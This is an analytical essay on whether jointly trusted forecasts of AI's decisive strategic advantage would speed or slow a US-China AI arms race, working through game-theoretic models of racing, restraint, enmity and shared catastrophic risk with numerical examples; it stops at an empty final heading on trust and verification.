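# Would trusted forecasts of AI's decisive strategic value speed up an arms race?

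## What the forecasts say and how rivals might respond

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change economies and the balance of power between states on the scale of an industrial revolution. Researchers, companies and government advisers publish forecasts of when it will arrive, what the first country to build it will gain, and what could go wrong. It is unclear how rival governments, especially those of the United States and China, would behave if they came to trust the same forecast.

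People often expect shared knowledge to bring rivals closer to agreement, and some recent work on AI is based on that hope. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) set out to build a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. For *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI study, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures and found none who felt confident predicting how AI will affect relations between states. Pruet and colleagues argue that a common account of the main uncertainties would provide a shared frame of reference.

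Rivals can agree about the facts, however, and still disagree about what to do. If both trust a forecast that AI will be strategically decisive, each has more reason to race. If they also trust a forecast that rushing would probably end in disaster for whoever does it, it is much less clear what they should do.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most human cognitive work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define it as AI that can perform most such tasks "at least as proficiently as the most competent humans", and reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond that level. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI that is good at AI research could help build a successor that is even better at it, a process called an "intelligence explosion". Rendall and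 colleagues think that AGI could be as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, which would make it a form of transformative AI. Transformative AI also includes systems that fall short of AGI in some respects but still upset the balance of power.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for "a level of technological and other advantages" great enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the same definition in *Against racing to AGI*. They point out that if AI gives the winner less than this, the losers may eventually catch up, so losing the race would be much less bad. The definition sets a high bar. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was stronger by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan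 and Iraq, yet he considers all three wars failures.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot correct or stop, with harm to every state. Bengio and colleagues confine the term to cases in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, which excludes ordinary malfunctions. They write that this can happen only if the system has abilities that could undermine human control, tends to use them that way, and has been deployed somewhere with enough access to do harm.

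Governments can race, speeding up development at the expense of safety, or show restraint, slowing down or pausing for the sake of safety. They also have more aggressive options. They can preempt a rival by deploying first so that it cannot, or launch a preventive attack, using force or sabotage to stop a rival before it grows stronger.

### Five claims inside one forecast

A prediction that AI will decide the future of the great powers combines at least five claims. A government could believe some of them and reject the rest, and each affects its behaviour differently.

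The winner's advantage is how much better it is for a state to win the race safely than to see a rival win it safely. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing for a dangerous military technology and call this advantage "enmity", or η (the Greek letter eta). A state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − η, where η is above 0 and at most 1. At η = 0.1, the loser keeps nine-tenths of the value of winning and has little reason to gamble. At η = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, so a state would prefer even a slim chance of winning safely to certain defeat. A forecast of decisive strategic advantage implies an η close to 1.

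The danger of losing control of AI depends on how likely that is and how bad it would be, and experts dispute both. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others doubt that AI will ever have the necessary abilities or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Whatever its size, this danger falls on winner and loser alike, so it cannot simply be subtracted from the winner's advantage. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models competing AI companies with the contest for the prize and the shared danger as separate forces, and can switch off each in turn. A belief in great danger gives a state reason to slow down only if it also thinks that its own speed adds to the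 danger.

Rivals' incentives also depend on when they expect advanced AI to arrive. The same 2023 survey, of 2,778 experts, put a 50 percent chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many experts have since moved their estimates to within a decade. There is little reason to race for something far off, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list early arrival among the assumptions behind the case for racing. But an early date also leaves less time to learn how to make the technology safe. In Gan's model, which uses numbers from a scenario rather than estimates of the real risk, one year of safety research at the standard rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. News that AI will arrive sooner therefore makes both racing and delaying look more valuable.

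Forecasts may also show which competitors are ahead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2021), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result, a wider gap raises the risk if hostility is high and lowers it if hostility is low. Individuals also seem to respond to being behind. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind pushed participants towards unsafe development, and unsafe choices persisted even where the private risk was substantial.

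The remaining claim concerns decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state with a performance lead of d wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−md)), where m measures decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10, and 99 percent if m is 50. Each state gains performance by giving up safety, so a high m makes cutting corners more rewarding.

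Decisiveness, or how much a lead improves the odds of winning, is easy to confuse with the size of the winner's advantage. A government could expect the winner to take everything and still think that a few months' lead barely alters the odds, because luck decides who makes the breakthrough. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, two widely read essays mentioned by Pruet and colleagues, explore how rapid progress could turn even a small initial lead into a decisive advantage. That scenario needs both a large prize and a race in which small leads matter, either of which could hold without the other.

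The distinction also helps explain a disagreement over whether rivals should know more about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, found that the danger rises as competing teams learn more about one another's capabilities. In their model the best performer always wins, which is the extreme case of decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax that assumption and find that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut safety drastically when they discover that their capabilities are nearly equal. Public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high.

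### What joint trust adds

A forecast is jointly trusted when both governments believe it and each knows that the other does. Washington and Beijing could both believe a forecast without jointly trusting it if their analysts reached identical estimates, classified them, and each assumed that the other side had not reached the same conclusion.

Common knowledge goes further because each side knows a thing, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose students have all heard that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else has heard. When one student says it out loud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but all the students now know that the others know.

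If the United States and China both endorsed a public assessment, each would know that the other accepted its forecast. Existing documents achieve this only partly. China is listed among the countries that nominated members of the advisory panel Bengio and colleagues consulted, but the United States is not, and a disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported the work. The two governments may well have read the same pages without either knowing what the other thought of them.

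### Two games

This extra layer of knowledge matters more in some contests between rivals than in others. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of such contests.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does best by racing whatever its rival does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing. Each cell in the table shows the outcome's value to state A, then its value to state B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

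| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 7, 7 | 1, 9 |
| A races | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 7 by holding back and 9 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 3 by racing. Racing earns A 2 more points in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 3 each instead of 7. The argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains. A state in this position would race on its private beliefs alone.

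In a coordination game, sometimes called a trust dilemma, each side does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. Lowering the reward for racing alone from 9 to 5 is enough to create such a game.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 7, 7 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now A does better to restrain if B restrains (7 against 5) and to race if B races (3 against 1). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither side gains by switching on its own. *The Stag Hunt*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, retells the traditional illustration, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or each settle for a hare. Each goes after the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same.

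The table shows how much trust restraint requires. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will restrain. Restraint is then worth 1 + 6p to A and racing is worth 3 + 2p, so restraint is better when p is greater than one half. But B is making the same calculation about A, so A has to consider what B expects of A, and what B thinks A expects of B. Private belief is therefore not enough. If both governments know that both see the contest this way, each has better grounds for putting p above one half.

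Knowledge of a rival's beliefs can also prevent restraint, because one government's belief in the prize is enough to start a race if the other government knows about it. Suppose that A values racing alone at 9, as in the prisoner's dilemma, while B values it at 5. B would hold back if A did. But B knows A's payoffs, so it knows that A will race regardless, and B's best reply is to race too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma.

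### The two arguments

A single forecast can describe both a great prize and a great danger, and those who expect it to speed up the race start from the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the conclusion, reconstruct the case for racing from four premises: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it brings decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who holds that advantage, and some rival is racing or is likely to. A trusted forecast of dominance supports the first three. If rival governments both trust it, the fourth follows, because each must expect the other to pursue the prize. Restraint then seems to mean losing everything, and an agreement to hold back seems fragile because the reward for breaking it is so large. On this argument, both sides race harder as their belief in the forecast grows. The contest is then a prisoner's dilemma, a claim that Abraham,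 Kavner and Moon put into mathematical form in 2025 for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended in 2024 that the United States start a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

The opposing argument is that if hurried development would probably end in loss of control, the state that finishes first does not gain a strategic advantage, because nobody controls the system. A passage that Mateusz quotes distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. A government that believes this does not want to race if its rival holds back, so the contest becomes a coordination game. On this argument, firmer belief in the forecast on both sides makes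 it safer for each to slow down, because each government knows that its rival expects the same catastrophe and has the same reason to stop short of it. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China and the United States both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence.

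## How a trusted forecast of decisive advantage strengthens the incentive to race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, argued in 2024 that a shared belief in powerful AI would make a safety treaty unworkable. Governments that believed in it enough to fear it would also realise that military and economic dominance was at stake, and that a country a few months behind might never catch up. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, quotes and disputes this argument. Much of the disagreement is about how a state's gains from racing compare with the danger its racing creates.

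### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, build a small model around that comparison. Two countries choose once, at the same moment, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first. Four quantities determine what each should do:

- A is the value of being first, which includes putting AGI to use as well as building it.
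- B is the value to the other country, which adopts AGI after its rival has built it.
- c is the cost of the added danger, such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or war between great powers. Both countries bear it in full if either one accelerates.
- x is the chance that a cautious country still finishes first against an accelerating one. It is always below one half.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first.

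When the rival keeps to the baseline, a country that does the same can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates instead, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that racing pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the gain from racing. It is the extra chance of winning that racing gives a country (0.5 − x), multiplied by how much better winning is than losing (A − B).

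When the rival accelerates, both countries bear the cost c whether or not the other country races too, so the danger doesn't affect that country's choice. Holding back is worth xA + (1 − x)B − c and racing is worth 0.5A + 0.5B − c, which is always more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about deploying AGI, where going first offers a slim chance of keeping control and following offers none. In the RAND model, then, danger restrains a country only if its rival is holding back. If the gain from racing exceeds c, racing is best in both cases and the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a coordination game.

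The table works through three sets of invented numbers, all with x = 0.3. The last four columns give one country's expected payoff.

| A and B | c | Gain from racing | Game | Both restrain | It races alone | It restrains alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 20 | 10 | 16 | Prisoner's dilemma | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 100 and 20 | 20 | 16 | Coordination game | 60 | 56 | 24 | 40 |
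| 200 and 0 | 20 | 40 | Prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 120 | 40 | 80 |

With a danger of 10, a country does better by racing alone (66) than by joining in mutual restraint (60). Doubling the danger to 20 reverses that and makes mutual restraint stable. The third row adds a trusted forecast of dominance, in which the winner gets twice as much and the loser gets nothing. The gain from racing rises from 16 to 40 and the dilemma returns, although the danger has not changed.

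A government need not be sure of the forecast for this to happen. Suppose it thinks the forecast has a one-in-five chance of being right and otherwise expects the old values of 100 and 20. Its gain from racing is then 20.8, which is more than the danger of 20.

The effect also depends on which part of the forecast the government believes. Raising A to 200 while leaving B at 20 gives a gain of 36, enough to restore the dilemma, but cutting B to zero while leaving A at 100 gives a gain of exactly 20, which leaves the country indifferent. If racing barely improves the odds, a huge prize may not be enough to restore the dilemma. With x at 0.45, the gain is only 10 even when the winner gets 200 and the loser nothing, so mutual restraint remains stable.

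### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Abraham and colleagues list several ways their assumptions could fail. Laggards might profit from the first country's work, making it better to come second than first, but this is incompatible with a forecast of decisive advantage. Accelerated development might also cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the accelerating country down, which would raise x and shrink the gain from racing. With more than two competitors, the incentive to race may be stronger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a critical number of firms, each races even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

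The most important simplification is the assumption that the danger does not depend on the prize. AI powerful enough to dominate every rival would probably also be harder to control, so a forecast of a larger A would also be a forecast of a larger c. If the gap between winning and losing doubles from 80 to 160 and c doubles from 20 to 40, the gain from racing becomes 32, still less than the danger, and the contest remains the same coordination game. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues similarly that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. A forecast of dominance strengthens the case for racing only if it raises the prize proportionally more than the danger.

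The prize, A, may also be smaller than it looks. It is an expected value, so it already allows for the possibility that the winner of the race never dominates anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even the first state to develop AGI may be less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage than advocates of racing assume.

In the RAND model, restraint means building AGI at an ordinary pace, so one country always loses the race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models restraint as a pause in which nobody builds superintelligence and both sides get a payoff of zero. Winning with a controlled AI is worth W, losing to a rival's controlled AI is worth L, and disaster is worth D, where L and D are negative. If P is the chance of disaster, a state that builds while its rival pauses expects (1 − P)W + PD. Racing is the dominant strategy only if this expected payoff is above zero.

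L, the harm from losing the race, does not appear in this condition because there is no race to lose under a mutual pause. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the break-even chance of disaster is 10 percent. A forecast that doubles the value of winning raises that threshold to about 18 percent, so racing is dominant over a wider range of risk. A forecast that only makes defeat look worse does not change the threshold.

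Defeat still affects how far a state must trust its rival. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, winning (W) is worth 1 and disaster (D) is worth −9, a mutual pause is stable. When losing (L) is worth −1, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause too. When L is −5, that threshold rises to 71 percent. Fear of being dominated can therefore end a pause that neither side wanted to leave. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models a moratorium on superintelligence and calculates how costly a disaster must be before states prefer to pause.

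In some models, racing is unavoidable because the states' calculations leave out the danger of losing control of AI. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state values its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive "rivalry coefficient". Safety work slows capability growth, so any state that pauses alone falls behind, and both choose less safety than would be best for the world. This follows from the assumption that governments see strategic defeat as an immediate threat and misalignment as a later problem. A trusted forecast of imminent loss of control would directly challenge that assumption.

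### What joint trust adds

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the prize and the danger, so their model describes rivals that already trust the same forecast. When the gain from racing exceeds c, racing is best whatever the rival believes, so this assumption makes no difference.

In the coordination game it matters a great deal. Let q be the chance that the rival restrains. Comparing the payoffs shows that a country should restrain only if

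q > (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

In the second row of the table, where the gain from racing is 16 and the danger is 20, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is more than 80 percent likely to hold back too. Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides, but it requires more trust than hostile governments usually have. A forecast that moves A to 110 and B to 15 raises the gain to 19 and the required confidence to 95 percent. The contest is still a coordination game, but restraint is now very fragile. If both governments trust the forecast, each also knows that its rival needs 95 percent confidence, which makes the rival less likely to hold back.

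Small doubts of this kind can start an arms race. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two governments that each know their own inclination to arm but must guess the other's. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither side armed, but a tiny fraction would arm regardless. A nervous government arms because its rival might belong to that fraction. This gives slightly less nervous governments a reason to arm, and the fear spreads step by step. When governments are uncertain enough about each other's inclination, an arms race is certain in the model's only equilibrium, however few governments would arm regardless.

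A forecast that both sides trust changes these guesses about the rival. If it predicts that the danger far outweighs the gain, each side can be fairly confident that the other is not determined to race. If it predicts dominance, each side has reason to suspect that the other is determined to race.

Baliga and Sjöström also find that talks can break the spiral, even without binding promises. If aggressive governments are rare enough, talks can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero. The most aggressive and the most peaceful governments both send conciliatory messages, because both mainly want the other side unarmed. Governments in between care most about matching the rival's choice, so they send a hawkish message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes any doubt about what the rival will do. A friendly message can therefore come from an aggressor. Baliga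 and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval accord limiting Germany's fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, which Hitler signed without intending to respect.

Talks of this kind do not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side races regardless of what it hears. Baliga and Sjöström note that a large advantage from striking first makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. In a later paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), they find that aggression on one side encourages aggression on the other when the first-mover advantage is large and the losses from conflict are small. A trusted forecast of dominance can thus remove the conditions under which diplomacy works best.

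Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China will both put speed ahead of safety if they agree that the benefits of reaching AGI first outweigh the risks, but that their incentives favour cooperation if they agree that the risk of catastrophe is greater. Abraham and colleagues think the latter happened with nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention.

Agreement that AI offers a decisive advantage is enough to start a race, but countries that agree it is dangerous will hold back only if each also expects the other to do so. Abraham and colleagues therefore call for ways to share information and verify commitments.

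### How soon AGI arrives

AGI development takes years, and governments can change their minds along the way. In a second version of the model, Abraham and colleagues let the two countries play many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, in which case both countries collect an interim return from ordinary AI and play another round. This return is C for each country if both are cautious, and F for a country that races alone. When AGI arrives, the game ends with the payoffs described earlier.

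If each country fixes its pace at the start and never changes it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × (gain from racing − c) < C − F.

The left-hand side shrinks as AGI becomes less likely to arrive in each round, because interim returns then accumulate for longer before anyone wins the prize.

In the first row of the table, the gain from racing is 16 and the danger is 10, a net gain of 6. Suppose caution earns 2 more than racing alone in each round. Restraint is then stable only if the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round is above 75 percent, which means an average wait of more than four rounds. If a round is a year, both countries must expect AGI to be more than four years away on average, and a trusted forecast that it is two years away would undo their restraint.

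If the prize is larger, they need a longer wait. With A at 200, B at zero and the danger still at 10, the net gain from racing is 30. The required chance rises to almost 94 percent per round, which corresponds to an average wait of 16 years. A forecast of both dominance and early arrival therefore weakens restraint more than a forecast of either alone.

These results depend on caution having a higher payoff than racing in the meantime, which the model does not establish. Racing might bring better products to market sooner, so that F exceeds C. In that case, this version of the game remains a dilemma however long the delay.

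Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries hold back until one races and then both race for good. A country that breaks the agreement gets a head start for only one round. Suppose mutual racing earns the same interim return as racing alone. With the numbers used above, restraint holds if the chance per round that AGI does not arrive exceeds about 32 percent, instead of 75. With the forecast of dominance, that chance has to exceed about 66 percent, instead of 94. The threat of retaliation offsets much of the effect of an early date, though a large prize still raises the required chance.

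Even if both countries trust the same forecast, restraint works only if each can see what the other is doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that can each speed up or pause at any time, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys, because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they find that firms stop at or below a certain level of technology if they observe each other perfectly and have common knowledge that both are rational. If each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, both can go past that level.

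A precise date for decisive advantage that both countries trust could do more harm than a range of dates with the same average. Suppose each round of their competition is a prisoner's dilemma and both know which round is the last. Both will race in the last round, because neither can be punished afterward. Restraint in the round before therefore can't win restraint later, so they race in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. When the last round is uncertain, the threat of retaliation can still deter racing.

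Timing also matters in simulations that do not assume far-sighted governments. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race through a series of development steps, with a small benefit for the leader at each step and a much larger prize at the end. Participants who ignore safety move faster and save money, but risk a setback that affects only them. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do well spread through a population. According to *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), companies that ignore safety are bound to win these simulations when supremacy is close. In longer races, with screening for unsafe conduct, the winners behave unsafely only when the risk is low. Because each setback affects only one participant, these results provide little evidence about a catastrophe that would strike every country.

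Repeated dealings may not help at all. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play gives rivals more chances to reward restraint but also more chances to do harm, and in this model it makes the competition worse. Adding AGI-enabled "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike also makes it worse.

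### Knowing who is ahead

A forecast of AI progress may also reveal how far ahead each country is. How dangerous that is depends on how much the rivals mind losing. In *Racing to the precipice*, each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners.

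For two teams and μ = 1.5, the model's formulas give the following chances of disaster. Enmity is another name for the winner's advantage.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead has less reason to take risks. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.2 if enmity is 1.

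Doubling enmity raises the danger by 17 to 25 percentage points in every column. Moving from private to public knowledge changes it by at most 4 points, lowering it slightly when enmity is 0.5 and raising it slightly when enmity is 1. With these numbers, convincing both sides that the loser will be at the winner's mercy raises the danger far more than telling them who is ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise that model by adding luck. The expected payoff of state i, racing against state j, is

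s_i × Pr(i wins) + (1 − η) × s_j × Pr(j wins),

where s_i and s_j are the two safety levels and η is enmity. Cutting safety improves a state's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on decisiveness, m, but makes its victory more likely to end in disaster.

Suppose that two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.8, with enmity at 0.9, so that each expects a payoff of 0.44. One of them then cuts its safety to 0.7. If m is 10, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 73 percent and its payoff rises to 0.53. If m is 1, its chance of winning barely changes and its payoff falls to 0.41. The payoff also falls, from 0.76 to 0.71, if m is 10 but enmity is only 0.1. In this example, a state gains from cutting safety only when it would lose a great deal by coming second and a small lead is likely to decide the race.

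Decisiveness also determines whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is riskier. When the best performer is sure to win, public knowledge creates danger whenever the second state is close behind the first. Private knowledge creates danger only when the winner is weak, which means both states are weak. If skill matters a lot, two weak states are much rarer than two closely matched ones, so secrecy is safer.

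As decisiveness falls, a small cut in safety gives a state less of an advantage. Well-informed rivals that are nearly level quickly become more careful, because each was cutting corners to gain a tiny but decisive lead. States that know only their own strength adjust more slowly. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness (m) is above about 6 and safer when it is below.

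### Which parts of the race the forecast changes

A forecast of decisive advantage most directly affects enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that enmity can be high because two states are already bitter rivals, or because the technology would increase capability so much that losing the race would threaten a state's security. Even hostile states would not take great risks to be first with a new fighter jet, since coming second would do them little harm. A trusted forecast of such an advantage can therefore raise enmity even between states that had tolerable relations.

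A trusted forecast of decisive advantage may change how the weaker side behaves. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard close to the leader will gamble on a risky technology if the two are highly adversarial. Enmity does more harm when the loser's tests are also dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that each state then invests less in safety, because its own precautions protect it less when its rival's choices also affect the outcome. If the race is also highly decisive, it can become extremely dangerous even when enmity is fairly low.

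Decisiveness depends on how reliably research effort turns into success. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. A forecast of dominance raises decisiveness only if it also shows that small leads compound.

The atomic bomb shows how beliefs about decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take to build, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was consuming 0.4 percent of US GDP. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race became more decisive, and more dangerous, as uncertainty fell. The United States was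 also at war by then, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't separate its effect from that of the war.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress are also likely to think the race is decisive. A forecast of early AGI could then do harm in two ways, by shortening the time in which restraint is worthwhile and by persuading governments that small leads matter. In 2023 they warned that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could add needless risk. They gave language models as an example because experts then thought transformative AI was decades away. That example is now dated, but the warning still applies to any forecast that overstates the value of a short lead.

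Rivals may also disagree about how decisive the race is, a possibility that Emery-Xu and colleagues leave to future work. A state that privately doubts the value of a small lead might still cut corners if it thinks its rival believes in that value, because it would expect the rival to cut corners first.

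## When a trusted forecast of lost control makes restraint rational

A state that expects a race to end in loss of control has less to gain from finishing first. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues try to work out how much danger would make two hostile states hold back.

### How much danger it takes

In their model, two states each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control gives both states a payoff of −C. C has no upper limit, so loss of control can be far worse than total defeat. *Racing to the precipice* did not allow for that possibility.

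Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and still wins does so safely. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. The 15 percent is a judgement that falls between these estimates.

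Racing while the rival pauses also adds 0.15 to a state's capability lead. A state with a total lead of Δ wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ measures noise in the contest. Equal rivals have even odds when they choose the same policy, but one that races alone wins 82 percent of the time if σ is 0.1 and 68 percent if it is 0.2.

The model has four possible results:

- Both states pause, because catastrophe would cost too much.
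- Both states race, because each fears defeat more than catastrophe. The prisoner's dilemma is one case of this.
- Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, which makes the contest a coordination game.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard sees its only chance of overtaking.

Two thresholds for each state determine which of these occurs. Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both follow the same policy, let s be the safety level of a state that races (0.85), and let B be (1 − s) / σ. A state prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

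C > W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × r − 1.

It prefers to pause even while its rival races if

C > sW / (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × r − 1.

For equal rivals, r is one half, and the formulas give these values:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Noise (σ) | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | A state pauses even against a racing rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
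| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The next table shows one state's expected payoff for three levels of danger, with W at 1 and noise at 0.1.

| C | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Coordination game |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

Unlike in the RAND model, enough danger can restrain a state even when its rival is racing, because the danger depends on how careful the winner was. A state that pauses alone still has an 18 percent chance of winning safely, and its caution cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12. Because the state gives up most of its chance of victory for this small reduction in risk, it would pause alone only once C reaches 8.9.

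A forecast of decisive advantage raises W, which raises the level of danger needed to make restraint rational. If C is 1, a mutual pause is stable when W is 0.7 but not when W is 1. The game stays the same only if C + 1, the distance between a safe win and a disaster, grows in proportion to W.

### Reading the noise and the risk

Roussel and colleagues interpret noise as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that certainty about its feasibility encourages racing. But in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one state always builds it. The noise is better understood as luck. It is the inverse of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so a noise level (σ) of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness (m) of 10.

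Real doubt about feasibility would mean some chance that nobody wins, whatever either state does. If racing and pausing were worth the same when nobody wins, the doubt would shrink all the differences between payoffs by the same proportion and leave the thresholds unchanged. The model therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that states have more reason to pause when a short lead does not decide the race.

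In the model, the 15 percent figure also sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. Doubling it to 30 percent lowers the first threshold for equal rivals from 1.6 to 0.6, but raises the second from 8.9 to about 21, because racing also becomes faster. But a forecast that AI will be harder to control gives no reason to think that racing is faster. If the risk doubles and the speed gain stays the same, both thresholds fall, to about 0.3 and 3.1. In that case, a forecast of a higher probability of losing control clearly favours restraint.

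When one rival is ahead, it has reason to pause at a lower level of danger than the other. Suppose W is 1, noise is 0.1, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both followed the same policy. Once C exceeds about 1.4, the leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does. The laggard pauses only once C exceeds about 3.6, because racing against a paused leader would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Between those values, only the laggard races. Above 3.6 both pause, and the laggard can count on the leader to pause because it knows the leader would do so anyway. A mutual pause between equal rivals is stable at a lower level of danger, but they also have to trust each other.

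### Why restraint still needs trust and verification

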